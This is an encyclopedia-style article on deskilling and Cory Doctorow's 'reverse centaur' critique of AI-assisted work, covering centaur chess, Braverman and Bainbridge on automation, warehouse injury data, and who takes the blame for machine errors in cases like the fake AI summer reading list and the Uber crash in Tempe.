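# Deskilling and the "reverse centaur" critique of AI-assisted work

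## Background: supervising machines and losing skill before AI assistants

Deskilling is a loss of skill in work, usually after a machine or a new way of organising a job takes over part of it. The word can refer to changes in jobs or in the people who hold them, and many disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) at work depend on which of the two a speaker means. Long before AI assistants, sociologists studied deskilling in factories and offices, and psychologists studied operators who monitored automatic equipment in chemical plants and cockpits. Chess players were early to work alongside machines that were better than they were. The word "centaur" also came from chess, and the writer Cory Doctorow later inverted it to "reverse centaur" to describe workers who serve machines.

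### Centaur chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he played with a computer's help in the first match of "Advanced Chess", against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Kasparov (2010) describes the match in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. Each player used chess software on a PC to check candidate moves for tactical blunders, which left him free to think about strategy. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers on both sides the match ended 3–3. Kasparov attributed this to the machine cancelling his advantage in calculation.

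Chess players came to use "centaur" for a team of a human and a computer, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. Outside chess, the word means a person who uses a machine as an assistant and stays in charge of the work.

The best-known result came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which entrants could combine people and computers in any way. Teams of people and computers outplayed the strongest computers, including Hydra, a machine built specially for chess. The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they were rated 1685 and 1398, and their opponents included grandmasters about 1,000 points stronger. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score roughly one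 point in 300 games. The pair ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers and won the final 2.5–1.5.

The grandmaster they beat in that final also had computers and a strong human colleague. The match therefore compared two ways of using machines, and is weak evidence of how amateurs compare with grandmasters in general. Kasparov likewise concluded that a weak player with a good process had beaten a strong player with a worse one.

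One tournament is weak evidence, but *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, examines all eight events in the series, which ran from 2005 to 2008. Regan used Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013, to grade 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Even at its height, the centaur's advantage depended on the measure used. Freestyle entrants took 42 of the top 50 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the average size of their errors.

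The advantage did not last. In November 2013 Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big...* reported that the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was already disappearing. As of 2008, a person with a computer generally beat a computer alone over a 90-minute game, because the person could rule out moves not worth the computer's time and compare the advice of different programs. By 2013 this was increasingly untrue. At a freestyle tournament in 2017 an engine (a chess-playing program) finished first on its own, and the best centaur came third. A forum post by avturchin, *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen as saying that "the centaur era lasted barely a decade". Popular accounts took longer to change, and Case (2018), in *How To Become A Centaur*, still presented the 2005 result as a general lesson about people and AI.

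Wins have become rarer in top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may legally use engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two more, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Edwards (2023) reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong events now regularly end without a single win. These draws suggest that the human contribution rarely decides a game, though they do not prove that the human contributes nothing, since two perfect players would probably draw as well.

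In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) resists the conclusion that anyone with a laptop could do the same. Edwards attributes the draws partly to the enormous time that correspondence grandmasters invest, and maintains that a person who understands the machine can still beat it. Most of the evidence for this is old, because the wins that Edwards presents as human discoveries predate the current neural-network engines. In the more recent game, Edwards spent dozens of moves on a plan that lay beyond the engines' search horizon, but the game ended in a draw.

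Some of the disagreement disappears once two comparisons are kept apart. A survey of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), writes *P* for performance, *H* for the human and *A* for the machine, and defines:

$$\text{augmentation} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\text{synergy} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H), P(A)\}$$

Augmentation is positive when a person does better with the machine than without it, and synergy is positive only when the pair also does better than the machine alone. A club chess player using a modern engine plays far better than they would alone, but probably no better than the engine would by itself. Synergy can also be negative, because a person who overrides a machine that is much stronger on a given decision is more likely to make the choice worse than better. The person may still be useful in other ways, such as setting objectives or handling exceptions.

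Human-engine chess teams may still be able to play better than the engine alone. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) paired a superhuman engine with Maia, a program that imitates human moves, and found high potential for the team to outperform its members. But the experiment used software both in place of the human and to combine the partners, so it remains open whether a real player could recognise when the weaker partner is right.

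*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players across conventional, centaur and engine-only chess tournaments. The abilities that helped players win with machines were unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess ability. Skill in choosing and tuning engines had partly replaced skill in playing chess.

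### Braverman: planning separated from execution

Centaur chess players chose their own engines and decided when to follow their suggestions. Most employees do not have that choice, and Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is the classic account of what happens to workers without it. Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, argued that management under capitalism tends to separate the conception of work from its execution. A craft worker both plans a job and carries it out, but managers study what the worker knows, move the planning into an office and hand back detailed instructions. They gain control over the pace and method of work, and they save money because a job divided into simple pieces doesn't need an expensive craft worker for each one.

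Braverman illustrated this with the machinist. A machinist on a conventional machine tool reads a drawing, decides the order of the cuts, sets the speeds and guides the tool. Under numerical control, which spread after the Second World War, a punched tape guides the tool instead. A programmer in an office prepares the instructions for the tape, while an operator on the shop floor loads the metal and watches. Braverman pointed out that the technology did not require this arrangement, since the machinist could have learned to write the programs. On his account, the employer's decision about who does the planning deskills the job more than the machine does.

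Critics object that automation often raises the demand for skill. It can remove the dull parts of a job and leave workers to diagnose difficult faults, and it creates work for programmers and maintenance staff. Braverman accepted that some workers gain, but expected many more to end up with simpler jobs. The machinist's case shows that an employer can use automation to remove planning from a job, but a single trade cannot show that employers usually do so, or that the workforce as a whole ends up less skilled.

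### Bainbridge: the ironies of automation

Evidence from control rooms supported the critics' point and revealed a new difficulty. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) what is left for a human operator to do once engineers have automated an industrial process. Her examples come from process plants and aircraft. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the expected one. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony as a solution that makes a problem bigger, and extend the idea beyond automation to the practice of designing work around human limits.

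The argument begins with the designer, who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. Designers can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator's two main duties are to check that the automatic system is working and to take over, or call someone who can, when it is not.

Taking over from a machine requires practised control. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may behave like a beginner after a long period of watching, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

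Knowledge also fades without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing the results. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to work this out. Someone who must respond suddenly to an alarm doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information.

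These difficulties occur together because operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they face unusual conditions with little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more skill and a lighter workload than average when taking over. The most successful automatic systems may require the greatest investment in training because operators rarely have to intervene.

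Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

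Even an alert operator has trouble checking an automatic system that engineers installed because it does the job better than a person. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, faster and by more precise criteria, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no sound basis for judging the results either, so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

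Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and some of its steps had better support than others. Her claim about the limits of attention rested on experiments, but she cited nothing for her claim that unused physical skills decay. Researchers later tested that claim directly, on pilots among others. Her argument is strongest for fast processes that nobody can simply stop. She observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so the result might differ when a checker can take an hour over a document.

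### Three meanings of "deskilling"

Bainbridge's paper touches on three different changes that writers call deskilling. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

A job is deskilled when it changes so that it demands less skill, whatever happens to the skills of the people who hold it. Bainbridge used the word in this sense for work "reduced to monitoring". Researchers detect job deskilling by comparing the job's tasks, and the training a new recruit needs, before and after the machine is introduced. Pay is a poor guide because, as Bainbridge noticed, workers in such jobs sometimes insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justified.

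Skill loss occurs when a person who once had a skill becomes worse at using it without the machine, as when an operator's control becomes clumsy after months of watching. Researchers therefore need to test unassisted performance, or how well someone does the task with the machine switched off. They need to measure the same people before and after a period of reliance, ideally alongside a similar group who kept working without the machine. Results with the machine switched on cannot reveal the loss, since a good machine may compensate for it.

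Never-skilling is a beginner's failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work the beginner would have practiced on. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A before-and-after test can reveal skill loss but would miss never-skilling, because a beginner has no earlier skill to lose. The useful comparison is between beginners who trained with the machine and those who trained without it, all tested unassisted.

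These changes can occur separately. A machinist who moves to tending an automatic tool may hold a deskilled job but keep their skills, at least for a time. In Bainbridge's control room, an operator can lose skill even though the job demands more of it in an emergency.

### The human in the loop

The operator in Bainbridge's control room is an early case of what engineers and lawmakers now call a human in the loop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) limits the term to an individual involved in one particular decision made together with an algorithm. Examples include a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic program and a pilot who shares tasks with an autopilot. Other writers distinguish a human "on" the loop, who oversees the process without taking part in each decision. Humans are "off" the loop when, for example, software rejects job applicants and nobody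 reviews the process or its results.

Debates about AI at work usually concern one such role, that of a person who reviews an automated system's outputs and is supposed to correct or override them. Neither definition requires the person to be able to do this well. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include people who rubber-stamp the machine's decisions in their definition, because laws often require a human without ensuring that the human can succeed.

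Crootof and colleagues trace this to the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that machines handle repetition well and people handle unusual situations well, and assume that combining them will provide both strengths. But the handover between them can introduce new errors. They cite the US road-safety regulator, which found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before a crash. A driver may be better than software at dealing with strange debris in the road, but not with less than a second to react.

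## What a reverse centaur is, and the argument built on it

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology critic, uses "reverse centaur" for a person who has to work as a machine's assistant. He was using the term by February 2021, and developed the idea in essays and lectures before publishing a book on it in June 2026. His typical example was at first a warehouse worker keeping up with robots, and later a professional who signs off on an AI's output. These workers face different problems, but he uses the same term for both.

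### From the warehouse to the human in the loop

Doctorow's *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021) defined a centaur as a human and a machine that do more together than either could alone. In a reverse centaur, "the machine uses the human for support". One example was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small mental tasks that software cannot do. Customers submit the tasks through software and never see the low-paid pieceworkers who do them.

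The other example was the automated warehouse. Robots can carry heavy loads for miles, but they are bad at picking single items from among goods of every shape and weight, so workers do the picking while robots do the carrying. According to figures Doctorow took from a Financial Times column by Sarah O'Connor, an average worker picks about 100 items an hour when walking around and more than 300 in the automated system.

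By Doctorow's definition, that picker is a centaur. The person and the robots together pick three times as much as the person would alone, and the robots could not do the job by themselves. Doctorow wrote that "the problem here isn't automation, it's power," and he objected to the pace of the work and to who benefits from it.

He addressed this difficulty in *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs* (2022), an essay on the drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels. The drivers work for subcontractors, but cameras in the vans feed software that monitors their faces and eye movements, and they have a quota to meet. Doctorow conceded that driver and software together do more than either could alone. He argued that the driver is a reverse centaur because the AI is the head and the driver is the body. He also described "tuyul" apps, which Indonesian drivers use to alter their dispatch software.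 For example, a driver can fake a location to book a passenger at a railway station without entering the traffic jam around it. Doctorow saw such tools as a way for workers to become centaurs, even though the job stays the same.

Doctorow added the human in the loop to the argument in April 2024, in *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*. It describes an employer that replaces staff with AI and keeps a few cheaper workers to look for the AI's mistakes. Doctorow argued that people cannot stay vigilant for rare errors, and that an AI's errors are hard to spot because they look plausible. For instance, AI coding tools kept inserting references to a software package called "huggingface-cli". No package had that name, but the real one would have if developers had followed their own naming conventions. A security researcher then published a harmless package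 under that name, and many companies built it into their programs.

Six months later, in *AI's "human in the loop" isn't* (2024), Doctorow added that experts who only supervise a system "get out of practice", and that responsibility for its failures shifts onto them. He used "accountability sink" for the worker who absorbs the blame, though the writer Dan Davies, from whom he borrowed the term, uses it for an arrangement that stops complaints about a decision from reaching anyone who could change it. He also borrowed "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

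In the same essay, Doctorow describes with approval the work of a human in the loop at the Internet Archive, a digital library that was scanning journals from microfiche. An AI identified the first page, last page and index of each journal, and a human operator checked its choices. The checks were easy, and little depended on them. Even for Doctorow, then, reviewing a machine's output is not enough to make someone a reverse centaur.

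From 2025 Doctorow put more weight on choice. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), he asked why some people are miserable using AI at work and others delight in it, and answered that the happy ones decide when and how to use it. In his December 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, he described the reverse centaur as "a machine head on a human body" and treated the accountability sink as one kind of reverse centaur.

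Doctorow's book defines a reverse centaur as "a human who is conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine", as quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped. Doctorow can turn off the lane-drift warning in his own car, and he contrasts this with the delivery driver who must sign into at least nine apps. The publisher's description, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), lists a driver, a warehouse worker and a programmer reviewing AI-written code as examples of reverse centaurs.

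### Choice, pace, direction and blame

These definitions combine four separate questions: who chooses the tool, who sets the pace, who directs whom, and who takes the blame. The Amazon driver is a reverse centaur on the first three, and blame for the machine's errors hardly comes up in that job. In other cases, a worker fits the definitions in some of these respects but not others.

Doctorow offers himself as an example of a centaur. He wanted to quote a podcast but could not remember which one, so he ran Whisper, an open-source transcription model from OpenAI, on his laptop over the last 30 hours of audio he had listened to, and did other work for an hour or two. Then he searched the transcripts, found the quotation and checked it against the recording. He chose the tool and set the pace. He would also have taken the blame for a misquotation, as any writer would, so taking the blame cannot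 in itself make someone a reverse centaur. It also helped that checking was quick, because he had to verify only one passage. Other transcription errors mattered only if they kept him from finding it.

Doctorow's favourable example from medicine is a radiologist who gets a second opinion. In the lecture, a hospital buys an AI tool and tells its radiologists to look again whenever the tool flags a tumour they may have missed. The hospital accepts that they may read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100. Doctorow said he would be "delighted" with this. The employer has chosen the tool, and its output affects where the radiologist looks, but the radiologist still makes the first reading and the final decision, and has time for both. A hospital could also use the same software in a way Doctorow condemns, with a few remaining radiologists approving the AI's readings at high speed.

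A freelancer who chooses to use AI can still be a reverse centaur if the workload requires it. One of Doctorow's examples is the writer of a newspaper's summer reading list that included nonexistent books. Doctorow did not know whether anyone had told the writer to use AI, but thought nobody could have done that much work without it.

A freelancer who takes on too much in the hope of earning more is harder to classify. Doctorow allows that centaurs may choose badly, and compares a cyclist who rides recklessly with a delivery rider who has an impossible quota. The more the freelancer would lose by turning down work, the more they resemble the delivery rider.

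In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's AI, Claude, ported Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner looks like the kind of programmer Doctorow has in mind in *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026), where he writes that when workers control how they use a tool, "we should defer to their own experience."

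But the port covered nearly 49,000 lines of the original code a day. Reading that much in eight hours would require a pace of about 100 lines a minute, far too fast for close review. Anyone supervising at that rate has to rely on automated tests and selective reading. Sumner directed the work but could not have checked all of it by eye. A hired programmer who had the same task, worked to someone else's deadline and could be fired over a serious bug would fit Doctorow's description of a reverse centaur.

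| Case | Who chose the tool? | Who directs the work? | Who answers for the machine's errors? | Can the person slow down? | Doctorow's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picker | Employer | Software | Hardly arises | No | Reverse centaur |
| Delivery driver | Employer | Software | Hardly arises | No | Reverse centaur |
| Doctorow with Whisper | User | User | User | Yes | Centaur |
| Radiologist with second opinion | Hospital | Radiologist | Radiologist | Yes | Centaur |
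| Freelancer with impossible workload | Perhaps the freelancer | Freelancer, within the workload | Freelancer | No | Reverse centaur |
| Sumner porting Bun | Sumner | Sumner | Sumner | Yes | None given |

Whether the worker can slow down is the only criterion that matches Doctorow's labels in every case he discusses. These examples are too few to settle a definition, but they suggest that control over the amount of work matters more to the idea than who picked the software. In these cases, robots and chatbots "pace" the work by making a higher output possible, which an employer or client then decides to demand. Braverman similarly argued that the machinist's job changed because of how the employer divided the work around the new tool.

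### Does the distinction only restate who wanted the tool?

Doctorow sometimes treats choice as the only difference between a centaur and a reverse centaur. *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Solove, 2026) quotes a passage from the book in which Doctorow bets that people who call a tool worse than useless have "had AI imposed upon them", and that those who praise it decided for themselves whether to use it. A sceptic could reply that "reverse centaur" then just means a worker whose boss wanted the tool, and "centaur" a worker who wanted it. The theory would explain little beyond the fact that people dislike having things forced on them, which is as true of a new expenses system as of AI.

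The examples of the radiologist and the freelancer partly answer this objection, because they show that the distinction depends on working conditions as well as on anyone's wishes. The radiologist is a centaur even though the hospital imposes the second opinion. The freelancer may have wanted the AI but is still a reverse centaur.

In Lacy's interview *Cory Doctorow*, for the magazine Red Pepper, Doctorow also says that automation led by workers tends to serve quality, while automation led by owners serves quantity. Researchers could test this prediction by comparing error rates and workloads in offices where staff controlled the introduction of an AI tool with those in offices where managers did. If the results were similar, the distinction would matter much less.

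The objection still counts against the idea that free choice makes AI safe to use. The operators in Bainbridge's control rooms lost practice and had trouble monitoring the automation, whether or not they had wanted it. In *How to Think About AI*, a June 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, Doctorow acknowledges that workers can make mistakes when they automate their own jobs, but maintains that as a class they are the best judges of how to use their tools. That may be true of a tool's usefulness, but it is less convincing for a gradual loss of skill, which workers may not notice in themselves.

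### Robots and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Warehouse injury records can provide evidence of harm that does not depend on workers' opinions of the machines. Doctorow claimed in 2021 that injury rates at Amazon had risen every year in proportion to automation. In the Democracy Now! interview, he said that Amazon's highly automated warehouses had "three times the injuries" of other warehouses because of automation. Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026).

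The 2021 claim cited an investigation by the news organisation Reveal. Company records showed that serious injuries were more common in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without between 2016 and 2019, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*. The suggested explanation was that robots led managers to raise quotas. Amazon responded that Reveal had mischaracterised the safety metric (Carrier Management, 2020).

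Later research found a more mixed result. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that robots were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones. The study used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, often led to lighter duties. Differences in how these light-duty cases were counted may explain part of the conflict with Reveal.

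The effect on the total depends on the mix. If severe injuries make up a share *s* of all injuries at a warehouse without robots, then the study's percentages imply that robots multiply the total by:

$$0.60s + 1.77(1-s)$$

This is greater than 1 unless severe injuries initially made up about two thirds or more of the total. A warehouse can therefore have more injuries after automation while sending fewer injured workers home.

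The study's other evidence suggests that the pace of work is one cause. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that non-severe injuries rose especially sharply in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of workers' online posts. People at robotic sites called the job less exhausting and better than working in an older warehouse, but some had to pick two to three times as fast. Even workers who liked the robots were evidently still exposed to the strain of repetitive work. The comparison is observational, though, and sites with robots may differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

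The robots also remove hardship. In GeekWire's *New robots are making Amazon's warehouses more efficient*, an Amazon manager recalls walking 20 miles a night as a picker in a traditional warehouse. The article also reports that US safety inspectors found in a series of investigations that Amazon workers were at high risk of muscle and joint injuries, partly because of the fast pace.

Doctorow's "three times" is higher than other published comparisons. In *Failure to Deliver*, the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions that often criticises Amazon, put the company's rate of serious injuries in 2024 at nearly double that of other warehouses. Neither figure isolates the effect of robots, because Amazon differs from its competitors in other ways, including its monitoring. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of the company's fulfilment centres, describes how managers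 use data from handheld devices to assess workers against productivity metrics, which a company can do with or without robots.

Amazon rejects the link between speed and injury. It says that in 2022 its overall injury rate and its rate of injuries causing missed work were both lower at sites with robots. In December 2024 a US Senate committee under Bernie Sanders accused the company of manipulating its injury data. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that there was "zero truth" to the claim of systematic under-reporting (*Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges*, 2024). In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon says that it delivers faster because it keeps goods closer to customers, and that it bases performance targets on what most workers at a site already achieve. It also cites a Washington State judge who ruled that regulators had not shown the pace of work to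 be hazardous.

Amazon and its critics also start their comparisons in different years. Amazon says its US injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. The unions' coalition sees no meaningful progress since 2020, when it put the rate at 6.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers. Its figure rose to 7.9 in 2021 and was 6.0 in 2024. Amazon and the coalition can both be right. If the two series measure the same thing, a 28% fall to the coalition's 2023 figure of 6.5 implies a rate of about 9 in 2019, so most of the improvement came between 2019 and 2020. More recently, Amazon reported that its worldwide rate improved by 14% in 2025.

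Doctorow's claim that automation causes more injuries is too broad. The best evidence suggests that robots reduce injuries that keep people off work but increase milder ones, probably in part because employers use robots to make workers do a narrower job faster. This supports his point about pace, but it has no bearing on whether a radiologist or programmer can supervise an AI, because warehouse pickers aren't there to catch the robots' mistakes.

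### The argument in five steps

The case about supervising AI needs evidence of its own. Doctorow makes it across several essays and talks, and it can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Employers buy AI to cut labour costs.
2. The remaining workers must check more output than they can check well.
3. They take the blame for what they miss.
4. Checking work without doing it erodes the skill that checking needs.
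5. So the arrangement harms the workers and the people they serve.

The first premise is an empirical claim about why companies buy AI. Doctorow puts it strongly in the book: "Bosses hate paying workers, more than just about anything else." A hospital that bought AI for second opinions and kept all its radiologists would be a counterexample, but a few such hospitals would not refute a claim about what employers usually do.

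Cost-cutting leads to overload only if careful checking takes a long time. Doctorow argued in April 2024 that a company saves nothing by replacing a programmer with AI if it must then hire two people to read the AI's code closely. Suppose that checking a report properly takes half as long as writing one. An employer could then dismiss half the writers and still have every report checked properly. If the employer dismissed nine in ten, the remaining workers would have only a fifth of the time they needed. The second premise therefore depends on how long proper checking takes, how many workers employers dismiss, and how well people spot rare and plausible errors. Doctorow adds that employers most want to replace senior programmers, who are expensive and also the most likely to catch a subtle bug.

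Court cases, disciplinary records and dismissals can show who takes the blame. Whether the blame is unfair is a moral question, and the answer depends largely on the second premise. Few people would object to blaming a reviewer for an obvious error they had ample time to find.

The fourth premise concerns skill loss, so testing it requires measuring how people perform without AI. Doctorow argues that experts who receive conclusions instead of problems lose their familiarity with how the relevant factors fit together. In the Red Pepper interview, he says overseers gradually become worse at catching the machine's errors. If he is right, the loss should also affect people who chose to use the AI, unless they keep doing some of the work without it.

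All four premises are empirical, but the conclusion also requires a comparison. Hurried checking leaves patients worse off only if they would otherwise have received something better, and for some the alternative might be a long wait. The argument also assumes that the AI makes mistakes worth catching. Doctorow often goes further and says that AI "can't do your job". Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, praises the reverse centaur analogy but thinks Doctorow's circle is wrong about what AI can do. The Bun port also makes Doctorow's sweeping claim hard to defend.

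The argument can do without it and needs only an AI that still makes some serious errors that a competent person with enough time would catch. As AI improves, fewer errors reach patients and customers, which weakens the case that the arrangement harms the public. But rarer errors are also harder for a tired reviewer to notice, so the person who signs off on the work may be no better placed to catch the ones that remain.

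## Who takes the blame when the machine is wrong?

Doctorow's third premise is that workers who check an AI's output take the blame for the errors they miss. He describes this with two borrowed terms, "accountability sink" and "moral crumple zone", which originally had different meanings.

### Accountability sinks and moral crumple zones

Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine*, uses the term "accountability sink" for cases where an organisation hands a decision to a rule book or procedure, so that nobody can answer for it. Today in the Markets' *Why accountability is an increasingly elusive endeavour* retells one of his examples, an overbooked flight from which the airline removes the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles. The employee at the gate did not set that policy and cannot change it, and a passenger who reached the chief executive would only learn that it was company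 policy. Complaining therefore does not change how the airline treats the next passenger.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*. It holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that standard, however angry the passenger is, the gate employee is not accountable for the decision because they cannot change it.

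Elish's term "moral crumple zone" applies when people do hold someone like the gate employee responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but protects the machine's reputation.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. Pilots recover from such a stall by lowering the nose. But the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action appeared to cause the problem.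 French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, alongside the crew's responses, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots.

Elish attributes part of this to aviation rules. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers the handover, so when a handover goes badly, the failure can only be assigned to the pilot.

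Elish finds the same pattern in coverage of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the equipment that started the accident. Elish does not deny that the operators and the Air France pilots made mistakes. She argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of control.

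Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the story became public. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which an operator was visibly present and the machine did what its designers intended. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. They also concern public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

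Doctorow's use of "accountability sink" is closer to Elish's idea than to Davies's. In 2025 he called the writer of a newspaper's summer reading list an AI's "accountability sink" because the writer was "being paid to take the blame". In Davies's sense, nobody has to take the blame, since everyone involved can truthfully say that the decision was not theirs. The same arrangement can still fit both senses. If complaints stop at a worker who could not have prevented the error, the managers who could change the system never have to deal with them.

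Doctorow also suggests that such arrangements may be deliberate, "a feature and not a bug". Elish allows for this but thinks they can also arise by accident. Misplaced blame is therefore not evidence that an employer planned it.

### The summer reading list

The reading list appeared in "Heat Index", a 64-page supplement that the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed in May 2025. It recommended 15 books, and the first ten did not exist, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025). The first entry was a nonexistent novel attributed to Isabel Allende, a real author.

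404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* revealed that the supplement came from King Features, a syndicate owned by the magazine company Hearst. Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago freelancer, had written most of it. He admitted using AI and failing to check its output. "No excuses," he said in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*.

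King Features said it had a strict policy against creating content with AI, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had fired Buscaglia. The Sun-Times said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section. Its owner, Chicago Public Media, acknowledged to 404 Media that it had not reviewed the section and had not historically reviewed the inserts it bought. In a statement quoted in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, the Sun-Times promised to make sure it "never happens again". The Inquirer removed the section from its publishing system. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025) reports that the Inquirer's publisher, Lisa Hughes, called the apparent use of AI a violation of the paper's policies.

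Doctorow's case for calling Buscaglia a reverse centaur depends on Buscaglia's workload. He cites the journalist Jason Koebler, who worked on similar lists as an intern at the Washington Monthly. Koebler was one of three interns under an experienced journalist, and a fact-checking department supported them. Buscaglia was doing the work of many such people across an entire supplement.

But Buscaglia had more control than the operators in Elish's cases. He chose to use AI, did not disclose it, and could have checked 15 titles in a library catalogue within minutes. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he should have taken more time. Whether he realistically could have depends on his fee and deadline, and on how many other pages needed the same checks.

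Buscaglia assembled the package in February, about three months before the newspapers printed it, so an editor at the syndicate or either newspaper had time to find the error. It is therefore hard to attribute the failure entirely to one overworked writer. Buscaglia deserved blame for not checking the list, but he was the only person known to have lost work over a failure that three organisations shared.

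### The crash in Tempe

The driver of a test car has a more explicit duty to watch the machine. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. At the wheel was Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver whose job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down until moments before the impact.

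Attention soon turned to the driver. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief, who told a reporter that Uber would "likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, described failures in Uber's software, which had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an estimate that it would otherwise have stopped the car in time.

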